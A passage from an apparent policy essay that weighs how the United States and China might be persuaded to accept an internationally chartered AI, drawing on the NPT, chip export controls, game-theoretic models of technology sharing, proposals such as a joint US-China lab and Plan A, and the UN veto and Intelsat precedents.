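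On this evidence, the technology was at best a supplement. It made the treaty more attractive to governments already inclined to sign, while alliances and threats brought in the more reluctant ones. A plan to win consent to a chartered AI by offering technology alone would have less support from nuclear history than its advocates tend to assume.

### How the promises fared

One weakness of the treaty is that a state can leave and keep the technology it received for joining. A member may legally enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, which Robichaud describes as stopping a screw's turn from a weapon. Under the basic safeguards agreement, inspectors see only the sites a government declares. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. It then wrote stricter rules, the Additional Protocol,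 but these apply only to the roughly 140 states that have accepted them.

North Korea went furthest, leaving the treaty in January 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. It had joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Article X doesn't require a state that leaves to give back what it gained as a member. Severe UN sanctions have hurt the country badly but haven't made it disarm. North Korea is small and poor. Nobody has tried comparable sanctions on a superpower, and either of today's AI leaders could veto them in the Security Council.

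The nuclear powers were slow to honour their side of the bargain. When the Cold War ended, two decades after they had promised to negotiate disarmament, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons. The world total has since fallen to about 12,000. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because the cuts came once each side was sure it could retaliate after any attack and no longer needed the extra warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

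The parties meet every five years to review progress. The latest conference, in New York in April and May 2026, ended without an agreed document, as did those in 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the immediate cause was one sentence on Iran. The United States insisted that the document say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards.

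The disarmament section is better evidence of how leaders behave. The United States, Russia and China spent much of the conference criticising one another's arsenals, but the five nuclear powers worked together, Flatoff and Kimball write, to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included a pledge of no first use, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. References to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons were also deleted.

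Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers afterwards that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their obligations if the five did not. The research group BASIC likewise argues that governments are eroding the treaty's authority by increasingly treating its obligations as separable. So far the damage is mostly to the treaty's reputation, since its legal obligations stand and North Korea is the only member to have left. But a state asked to give something up now for a later share in an AI's benefits will notice that the nuclear powers got what they were promised at once and are still negotiating over what they promised in return.

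### Paying importers with chips

The proposal that follows the treaty most closely is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. It suggests an International AI Agency that would set safety and security standards and check that countries meet them. Under a supporting Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, much as Article III of the NPT forbids the export of nuclear material without safeguards.

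Belfield would build this system in stages from existing export controls. Exporting countries would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry. They would then audit sellers and data centres at random, and later require security features on the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last stage. He argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries.

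Chips also have an advantage over reactors as a benefit offered in exchange for compliance. A reactor runs for decades, but chips fall behind newer models within a few years at most, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying them. Suppliers can stop selling to it if it breaks the rules. North Korea could leave the NPT with what it had learned, whereas the computing power of a country that left a chip agreement would slowly become outdated.

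Under this arrangement, importers would accept regulation and inspection in exchange for chips. The United States and its allies would keep control of the supply and get assurance that nobody is training dangerous models in a lightly regulated "compute haven". They would have to regulate their own AI companies too, but Belfield expects them to want that anyway. The agreement would hardly bind the United States against its will, because the only countries able to cut off its chips are allies that depend on it for their defence.

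China would probably remain outside the agreement. Belfield mentions Chinese objections to the export controls, American fears of espionage and general hostility between the two countries, though he notes that the agreement would let China buy chips again if it accepted verification. He also expects complaints of unfairness, particularly from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. His view that smuggling was small and insignificant has held up least well, since Epoch AI's median estimate attributes about a third of China's computing power to it.

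### A club of AI powers

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, ask which kinds of agreement have restrained a powerful military technology. They find only one multilateral kind with a strong record, which they call NPT+. Under it, a few states keep the technology and prevent others from getting it, agree among themselves on norms for using it, and compensate the states they exclude. For AI, the compensation could be access to models over the internet, letting excluded states use a system without holding its weights.

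A nonproliferation regime lets the leading states keep their lead, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is easier to set up than the alternatives. States also have less reason to cheat, since a tenth nuclear power changes the balance far less than the first did. Inspection can be less intrusive too, because tracking goods across borders is easier than monitoring what a great power does at home. Coe and Vaynman's theory also suggests that Washington and Beijing could share the work of coercing other AI developers, while most countries accepted cheap access to models.

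Such regimes weaken for three reasons. First, excluded states resent the burden, and companies in the leading states want to sell to them. Second, the powers neglect enforcement, especially against their friends. Third, monitoring becomes harder as the technology changes. Success makes the first problem worse, because controls look less necessary when the danger seems to have passed. After the Cold War, for example, the Western powers replaced a strict system of export controls on the Soviet bloc with a much looser one.

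A club like this protects the world only if the danger stops growing once its members have the technology. Nuclear weapons roughly met that condition, since a state that could already retaliate gained little from more warheads. AI may not meet it. If every improvement keeps giving its owner a large advantage at some risk of disaster, a race between two members could cause the same catastrophe as a race among ten countries with no club. The leaders would then have to restrain themselves, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Even the ban on biological weapons doesn't clearly qualify, since British analysts noted at the time that germ weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb.

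A chartered AI would fall under another of their categories, International Monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced technology. Their precedent is the failed Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946. They think a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits, but that powerful states would fear that rivals would cheat or that the institution would be captured. They conclude that it is too early to say which approach is most feasible for AI. Their history still weighs against a monopoly, because the only approach with a good record is the one that requires the least of the leading powers.

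### An agreement that would cost the leaders their lead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. The preamble borrows the NPT's language, but the agreement reverses the NPT's main principle, because the states with the most advanced technology would have to stop developing it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

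The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so neither country could train another model on that scale. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since methods that need fewer operations would otherwise make the limits ineffective. Companies could keep running existing models.

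The draft contains two exchanges. The first resembles the NPT and applies to countries that join later. They give up advanced AI development and get access to the coalition's supervised computing power, technical help and a share in safe applications, while countries that stay out face export controls, sanctions and, if they approach superintelligence, sabotage. The second is between the United States and China, and neither offers the other technology. Each stops racing in return for the other's restraint, which it verifies through inspectors and its own intelligence services, and each gets a veto over the coalition's decisions.

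Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would hold most of the world's computing power and have no more say than China. It would benefit mainly by being safer from a superintelligence built in either country. Scher and colleagues argue that pausing alone would gain the United States only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act.

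Whether a 10% risk is enough depends on how bad a government thinks extinction is. In the earlier illustrative calculation for a chartered AI, an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, while a race is worth 1.22 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one. At a 10% risk the race is worth 1.10, so the leader refuses even an agreement that carries no risk of its own, and it accepts one only when the risk of racing reaches 18%. But scoring a catastrophe as 0 makes it barely worse than losing to a rival. If the leader scores extinction at about −1 instead, a 10% risk is enough. The draft is therefore a reasonable bargain for a government that shares its view of the danger, but it concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing did as of mid-2025.

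The draft's exit clause is also meant to fix the weakness in the NPT's. According to a companion post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a state that leaves must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others may still act against it if it later races for superintelligence. This would work well against a middle-sized country. But a superpower that wanted to leave would have to help disable its own data centres just when it had decided it needed them, and only the other superpower could make it do so.

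An AI treaty would also have to meet a stricter standard. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down but didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. The world has lived with nine nuclear powers, but they believe a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, so an AI treaty would fail if it let even one be built.

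### Reactors, bombs and general-purpose AI

The nuclear bargain depended on separating peaceful from military uses well enough that a country could renounce the bomb and still have nuclear power. The separation was never perfect, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already warned that the two uses follow the same path for much of the way. But uranium for most power stations contains 3 to 5% of the fissile isotope, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference.

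There is no comparable measurement for AI. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers, and the chips that train it also run hospitals' and banks' systems. Robichaud adds that the IAEA knows what a safe civilian reactor looks like, whereas nobody has agreed on which AI activities are unsafe. He also says that specialists fear a badly aligned civilian system as much as a military one. Providing access over the internet solves part of the problem, because the supplier keeps the model's weights and can refuse dangerous requests. But it leaves the user dependent on the supplier, unlike a country with its own reactor and fuel.

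Restraint in AI would require every state to give up more than nuclear restraint did, and the leaders would give up the most. A state that gave up nuclear weapons lost a military option, whereas a leading AI power that gave up frontier development, or put it under a chartered AI, would also lose income and scientific progress. The nuclear powers could offer other states something they had in plenty in return for restraint. Under a charter, the states with less computing power and weaker models would have to find something to offer that the United States and China want.

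Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons also had a stronger ally to protect them, or a superpower ready to punish them if they refused. Neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally, and each would be the only country able to punish the other.

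## Paying for consent with money, technology and access

States that want a charter would have to offer the leading powers enough to make ceding control worthwhile, but most schemes for sharing the gains from AI would have the leading powers pay other states. Such payments may persuade those states to stay out of a race, but they give the leading powers little reason to surrender control.

### Who pays whom

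Any state can make a side-payment to any other. Europe and Japan might pay the United States to join a charter, the United States might pay China, or China might pay the United States. But only a state that has advanced AI can share its benefits. A leader shares power, rather than just benefits, when it hands over something that changes the balance of power between itself and the recipient, such as model weights, offensive weapons technology or a veto over the use of its best system. The difference often depends on whether the leader can take back what it gave. Rented computing power is a benefit because the owner can switch it off, while chips shipped abroad for good are a source of power. A large enough sum of money is also a source of power, since the recipient can buy chips with it.

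The leading powers share power by agreeing to a charter. If the charter also obliges them to share benefits, they give up some of both, and any compensation must come from other states, from each other or from what the chartered AI produces.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three ways to share benefits. A leader can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, talent and training methods, give access to finished systems, or pass on part of the proceeds, for example from company profits or taxes. Some supporters want to speed up growth in poorer countries, and others want those countries to have a say in technology they now import. A leader gains little from either. It gains more from the third motive, which is geopolitical, because recipients may help enforce its export controls, protect its companies'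 data, accept its safety rules and buy its products.

Dennis and colleagues also list what could go wrong. Markets might spread the benefits without any scheme, governments' interests might conflict too much for one to work, and wider access might put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Leading states might refuse to share anything valuable, or use what they share to coerce the recipients. They recommend starting with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure, and setting up a forum to discuss anything more ambitious. This is sensible development policy, but it was not meant to win a superpower's consent.

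Sharing AI's benefits could also serve American interests. Washington could offer benefits to states that join a coalition to restrict dangerous AI, or it could share them to protect its lead and spend the time gained on safety. It might offer China narrow defensive systems, such as ones against biological attack, if China stopped its riskiest projects. It could limit what it shared by offering a model one to three generations old, monitoring its use, slowing it down or cutting off access.

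These limits let Washington make the offer without giving up much, but they also give Beijing little reason to accept it. A government is unlikely to give up its own frontier AI programme for a service that its rival can end at any time, so China would probably ask for a share of power instead. Paying states for restraint also rewards them for having a programme to restrain, and a government that expects such an offer may speed up its AI programme so that it is offered more.

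### What other states could offer the leaders

Leading AI powers need chips and chipmaking equipment from other states. Friedman names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union among those with leverage over the supply of AI chips, and expects them to bargain for technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the industry's profits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits.

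But the United States already buys these things. An offer to keep selling them would be valuable only because the suppliers might otherwise stop, which makes it closer to a threat than a payment. Offers of talent, markets and capital have the same weakness, because American companies already hire researchers from all over the world, sell to most of it and raise money from foreign investors. Other governments could improve the terms, perhaps with lower taxes on American AI services or easier visas, but this is a small return for giving up control of the technology.

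China would gain more, because American and allied export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of its reach. Access to those machines might be the most attractive thing that countries outside the two leading powers could offer China. But it would also help China close the gap in computing power, so Washington would object, and the countries that make the machines depend on Washington for their defence.

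The value of political concessions is harder to estimate. Beijing might want a concession over Taiwan more than any amount of equipment, but this would trade Taiwan's security for Beijing's consent to the charter. Washington might want better trade terms or more military spending by its allies, but it can already press for both without giving up anything in AI.

China has more to offer the United States than a typical laggard. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, lists goods that China leads in producing, including batteries, rare earths, transformers, power plants and industrial robots. American data centres need electricity and the equipment to deliver it, so a secure supply of these goods could be very valuable to Washington as long as human-built industry limits the growth of AI.

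None of this comes close to what a leader might think it was losing. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, puts the value of automating the whole economy at about $40 trillion a year. A leader that expected to capture a tenth of that would be giving up $4 trillion a year, roughly the output of the British economy. Other governments could not pay this from their budgets. They could promise the leader a larger share of what the chartered AI produced, but that promise would be only as reliable as the charter.

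Payment also faces the commitment problem, since whichever side delivers first has to trust the other. The other states could put the money in escrow until the leader delivers, but the third party holding it would have to be one that neither side could control or coerce. The money also would not protect a state that had given up its means of defence, however large the sum.

### Sharing old technology to prevent a race

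In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of a race by sharing technology. They labelled the paper preliminary, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which hosts it, lists no later version.

In their model, two states hold stocks of AI knowledge, and the gap between them is the number of discoveries by which one is ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier might turn out to be transformative AI, which would end the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss. Neither state knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

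Under this bargain, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader doesn't share the final breakthrough. If either breaks the agreement, both race from then on.

Stafford and Trager give an example in which research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. One in ten frontier discoveries is the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Accidents from one state's research reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 per period on average. The winner of the race gains 1 per period, the loser loses 4, and both discount the future by 5% per period. Solving the model with these values gives the payoffs below. The leader's payoffs are calculated just after it has made a discovery, when it must decide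 whether to share. All the payoffs exclude the value of knowledge the states already have.

| Gap | Leader shares | Leader withholds and races | Laggard stays out | Laggard races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 | 23.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | −2.4 | −4.7 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | Leader defects |

Handing over a discovery creates no value in this model, because the leader loses exactly the 0.45 per period that the laggard gains. The deal's benefits come instead from the laggard's savings on research, fewer accidents for both, and the leader's certainty of reaching the breakthrough first. At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is already so likely to win that certainty isn't worth handing over a discovery. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks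 effect.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. If the loss from defeat is 1 per period instead of 4, the two states cannot agree at any gap, because the laggard would be willing to stay out but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share. A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without compensation when ordinary discoveries have low value, but no gap makes both sides willing when their value is very high. The table measures the gap in discoveries, not months, so it can't be used to look up the American lead of seven to nine months. Still, the model suggests that a growing lead would make China keener on such a deal and the United States less willing to offer compensation for it.

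The deal can survive some secrecy. In one extension, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. A laggard that cheats still has to fund its research, cannot openly use what it finds, and risks an accident that reveals the cheating. Cheating isn't worth it if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This works for some parameter values, but the deal can collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, because the laggard cannot distinguish that from cheating.

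Leaks leave the leader with less to offer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that, even without an agreement, closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month by absorbing knowledge from the frontier. Kokotajlo thinks much of China's progress comes this way, through published ideas, probable espionage, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Beijing would concede little for knowledge it expects to get anyway, though Washington would also give up less by sharing it.

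### Why knowledge can hold where cash cannot

The leader could instead pay the laggard in cash. Suppose the laggard would abandon the race once it was five discoveries behind. The leader pays it to stay out and continues its own research, so the gap widens. At a gap of five, the leader can stop paying without provoking a race. The laggard knows this, so at a gap of four, when one more discovery would end the payments, it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that and stops paying at three, which gives the laggard reason to race at two. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal never begins. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race.

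Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the gap from widening. The laggard can resume the race on the same terms as at the start. The leader keeps sharing to prevent that, so the bargain holds without a court or world government to enforce it.

In some of the cases that Stafford and Trager computed, both kinds of payment work, and in others only cash does. Cash deals are most fragile when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when the payments will stop. Ordinary advances in frontier AI have come very quickly, but there is more dispute about how far off the breakthrough is.

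Like cash, access to a model over the internet leaves the laggard less able to race over time, because it can use the system without learning how to build one. Of the three kinds of benefit-sharing that Dennis and colleagues describe, only sharing the resources for development would preserve the laggard's threat to race, and that kind is also the most likely to spread dangerous capabilities. A laggard could protect itself a little by halting its programme without dismantling it, but the programme would become outdated as the frontier advanced.

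A promise to share after the breakthrough lacks even this protection. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-played AI races, considers a case in which China promises to let Western states develop independent systems if it makes the breakthrough first. According to the paper, preventing China from reneging would require the two sides to build very robust safeguards into the AI systems beforehand and let each other check that the safeguards were there. They would therefore have to cooperate on some of the most sensitive technology even if they did the rest of their research separately.

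### If neither state may own the breakthrough

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader still gets transformative AI first and keeps it. A charter would take it away. Changing one assumption in their example, which the paper does not do, shows how much this matters. If the finished system goes to a common authority and leaves each state neither better nor worse off, the winner's gain of 1 per period and the loser's loss of 4 both become zero.

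The leader's payoff from sharing then falls from 26.8 to 18.6, which is less than it expects from a race at any gap. The laggard's payoff from staying out rises from −2.4 to 32.1. The laggard is now eager for a deal, and the leader needs to be paid to agree. At a gap of 2, the laggard could regain the leader's consent by paying it about 0.7 per period until the breakthrough. These payments would cost less than a quarter of what the laggard gains from the change. Alternatively, the charter could give the leader a position worth 0.9 per period, compared with 1 for owning the system outright.

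A bargain is possible in theory because the laggard fears defeat much more than the leader wants victory. If the defeated side lost only 1, there would be less to gain from a charter and less to offer in exchange for consent.

Enforcement is the harder part. The laggard's threat to resume racing protects the agreement only until the breakthrough, after which neither state has any moves left in the model. This does no harm under the original bargain, because the leader keeps the system. Under a charter, the leader would have to hand over the finished system when the threat no longer works. Technology-sharing might therefore keep the peace on the way to a chartered AI, but it could not secure the handover. For that, the states would need joint custody of the system before it was finished.

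### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose something close to this. They reject disarmament because a country that gave up advanced AI would lose new medicines and wealth as well as weapons. They note that a model is software, so its owner can share a copy at almost no cost and keep using it. If each country gave the other its best model, neither would gain a decisive advantage. But either could secretly develop a better one and share an inferior version.

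Their solution is for the two governments to build the world's best AI laboratory together, perhaps by merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would offer the highest pay, the most computing power and the best colleagues, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. Each country would get its own version of the resulting model, adjusted to its politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, because a country with a superb model but few chips to run it on would still be vulnerable to its rival.

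Goldstein and Salib say of this peace that "its only cost is giving up a shot at ruling the world". But the United States would also have to give up its lead in computing power. By Epoch AI's count, the two countries hold 82% of the world's AI computing power. To split that equally, the United States would have to hand over 31% of the world total, or 43% of what it has. If the United States kept all its chips, China would need new ones equal to 62% of today's world total, while the United States added none. Splitting only inference compute would make the transfer smaller, but it would still be one of the largest gifts of strategic technology that any state has made to a rival.

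The laboratory also works only while it stays ahead of everyone else. If an American company secretly overtook it, China would be in the same position as before. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to restrain or absorb their own private developers and let each other check that they had done so. The proposal contains little detail on how they would do this.

The laboratory does have the strength that Stafford and Trager found in shared knowledge. Chinese and American researchers would learn the same methods, so either country could leave and compete. But each country would run its own version of the model, so no common system would have authority over them. The proposal preserves a balance between two powers, whereas a charter would require them to create and obey a third authority.

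### Plan A

AI 2040's Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would leave AI development to competing companies but slow them all down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, summarises the terms. The United States and China would locate an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them into licensed data centres, which each side could inspect. They would set a common limit on how capable models may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

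The plan also requires companies to publish how they train their models, but not the weights. This is China's main incentive to agree. American companies would lose their lead in algorithms, the methods that determine how much a developer can get out of its chips, and Chinese companies could catch up. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future wealth, but would have no real vote. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion a nice gesture and not strictly necessary, which suggests that the plan depends little on their cooperation.

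If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing. Every chip might need a regular code from the rival country to keep working, or each side might build on foreign soil within its rival's reach, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo suggests that host countries could ask for money, part-ownership or a view of what goes on inside the data centres. Territory is one of the few things a country without an AI industry can offer the leading powers.

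Plan A delays most of the transfer of control. Around 2040, once researchers were very sure that the AIs were aligned, governments would give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to decide policy. Until then, each government would regulate its own companies.

| | Joint laboratory | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops frontier AI | One laboratory backed by both governments | Competing companies under a common limit |
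| Training methods | Shared between the two countries | Published for everyone |
| Computing power | Inference compute split about equally | The United States keeps an advantage |
| Pace | Fast enough to stay ahead of every other laboratory | Superintelligence delayed until about 2040 |
| Who runs the resulting AI | Each country runs its own version | Companies in many countries, until aligned AIs take over some state powers |

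Published methods cannot be withdrawn, unlike access to a model. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed limiting new methods to vetted researchers, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any method efficient enough to produce superintelligence with few chips, and could use it secretly. Publication carries the same danger and also reveals the methods to everyone else.

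### What Beijing wants and Washington would refuse

Plan A's main offer to China is open to Friedman's objection that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that attract Beijing. Inspections would not help, because a state can be sure that its rival is keeping an agreement and still dislike the terms. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger international one that exposed their research and loosened the Party's control.

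Publishing every American training method would help China catch up, and opposition to giving China such help is strong in the American industry too. In a paper on how the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that America and its allies are ahead and mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage, partly by not making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but not in computing power, and that the plan would even lock in some of the US advantage in chips. He agrees that sharing algorithms is "a serious concession to China", and sees it as the reason China might sign. He says anyone who finds the terms too generous can ask for something in return, and he has no strong view on where the bargaining should end.

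He is right that negotiators can adjust the terms, but the term he offers Washington may be the one Beijing can least accept. If both countries know the same methods, each country's computing power determines how many copies of a model it can run. At today's shares, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib wanted an equal split for this reason, so even supporters of a deal disagree on its most important term.

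Trading algorithms for chips also changes only how the two sides divide the gains. In the earlier example of two over-optimistic governments, Washington demanded 64% of the total and Beijing 36%, which left nothing to gain from a deal. Beijing put its chance of winning the race at 45%. If it saw no risk of catastrophe in the race, it would demand the full 45%, and no exchange of concessions could satisfy both sides. But if it lowered that estimate to 20%, it would settle for 20%, and a deal would be possible even though it still saw no danger in AI itself.

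Kokotajlo expects something like this change of mind. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. He thinks they are unlikely to want a deal while they believe both, but might later realise that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. The LessWrong essay is doubtful, on the grounds that China is ahead in many industries, an eight-month lag in AI may not prove decisive, and China's leaders might not recognise the danger even if it did. Replying for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but argues that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

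That reply works for each country separately, but an agreement needs both to be willing at the same time. News that makes one side more willing tends to make the other more confident. In Stafford and Trager's table, for example, both cooperate only at a gap of 2. Kokotajlo guessed that the United States was less likely than China to end up wanting a deal, because it is ahead. His reasons for it to sign anyway are fears of losing control of AI, of a president or a company using AI to end American democracy, and of a third world war. Slowing down would address all three fears without any payment from China.

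The people who wrote the plan have published estimates of 3% to 20% for the chance that something like it will happen. Friedman reports that their analysis gives a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) call a grand bargain on AI between the two countries neither realistic nor desirable, and prefer narrow talks on the most extreme risks. Friedman would likewise start with small exchanges that either side can reverse, such as relief from some export controls in return for access to declared civilian data centres. These are easier to agree on because neither country gives up much, but for the same reason they would not persuade either country to consent to a charter.

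Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then ask China to match it. He suggests requiring American companies to spend 80% of their computing power on customers and only 20% on research and training, which he guesses would slow American progress by 25% to 50%. Because China learns so much from American work, he expects it to slow down too and to catch up only a little. If he is right, the United States could accept some restraint without getting anything in return, but it would still have no reason to hand the technology over.

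Plan A also leaves open who decides what to ban. In one scene, a Chinese company discovers a promising but risky way for models to learn on the job, American regulators object, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The LessWrong essay argues that governments would hesitate to give a rival power over their data centres before settling how to resolve such disputes. The threat may also be unequal, since the country whose economy relied less on AI would lose less if both sides carried it out. Money and technology would not settle that worry, and a state that accepted this risk would also want a say in the decisions that might lead a rival to act on its threat.

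## Paying for consent with votes and vetoes

Strong states have accepted institutions that bind them in return for favourable voting rules, which cost the other states no money. The best-known explanation is the political scientist John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), which studies the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The leading victor could try to dominate the other states, abandon them or bargain with them. If it bargained, it accepted limits on its use of power, and weaker states accepted an order that suited the victor because they feared domination or neglect. The victor gained rules that could outlast its advantage, since states that have adapted to an institution find it hard to replace.

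The bargain appeals most to a state that expects its lead to shrink. A state that expects superintelligence to make its lead permanent has much less reason to settle the rules early.

### The veto as the price of the United Nations

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action, and its resolutions bind every UN member. Under the 1945 Charter, a substantive decision needed seven of the Council's 11 votes, including those of all five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, consider a veto of this kind close to inevitable. Congress had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and made clear that it required a veto this time. The Soviet Union would then need one too, and Stalin demanded it at Yalta in February 1945. The veto seemed more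 important because governments expected the UN to have a serious military force. In July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

As Ikenberry's theory would predict, Britain and France have kept their vetoes long after losing their empires, and amending the Charter still requires the consent of all five permanent members. This protection is imperfect, however. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic against American wishes, without needing an amendment.

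The permanent members gave up very little for this privilege, because the Council cannot act against any of them without that member's consent. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that both superpowers were using the veto on lesser matters within a couple of years. The Soviet Union was, but the United States did not cast its first veto until 1970, because it could usually win the vote before then. A charter with the same vetoes might well win the consent of the United States and China, but its AI could then police every country except those two, which matter most.

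A narrower veto would let each leading power block changes to the AI's mandate but not the AI's actions under it. Each power would give up more control, because it would be bound by the mandate it had signed, but it could still block any change that would make the terms worse for it.

### How the United States gained and lost control of Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because the United States could have built the network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country had a substantial technological lead. COMSAT, the company Congress created in 1962 to run the project, raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it had to sell. Washington committed to an international system before consulting any other government.

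It did so largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which was ahead in the space race. A network serving poor countries would spread American influence, but imposing it on them would have undermined its propaganda value. Other countries also had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and each had an equal vote in the body that allocated radio frequencies. An international project also preempted the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would have served mainly rich countries.

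Voting shares depended on each country's expected use of the satellite system. The 1964 treaty, reprinted in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Most matters needed only a simple majority, which the United States had by itself. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 points more than the largest voter held. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so even with their support the United States needed some European votes. After 60 days of deadlock, the required margin for some early decisions fell to 8.5 points, exactly those three countries' combined share. Newcomers could get at most 17% of the votes between them, which kept the American share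 above 50.6%.

In *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race* (2025), a review of a history of the project, the historian Asif Siddiqi writes that the United States paid "lip service" to a truly global system while keeping the real power. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but lacked the technology. France and West Germany built two satellites in the 1970s, but they needed American rockets to launch them. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that NASA launched the satellites on condition that nobody used them commercially.

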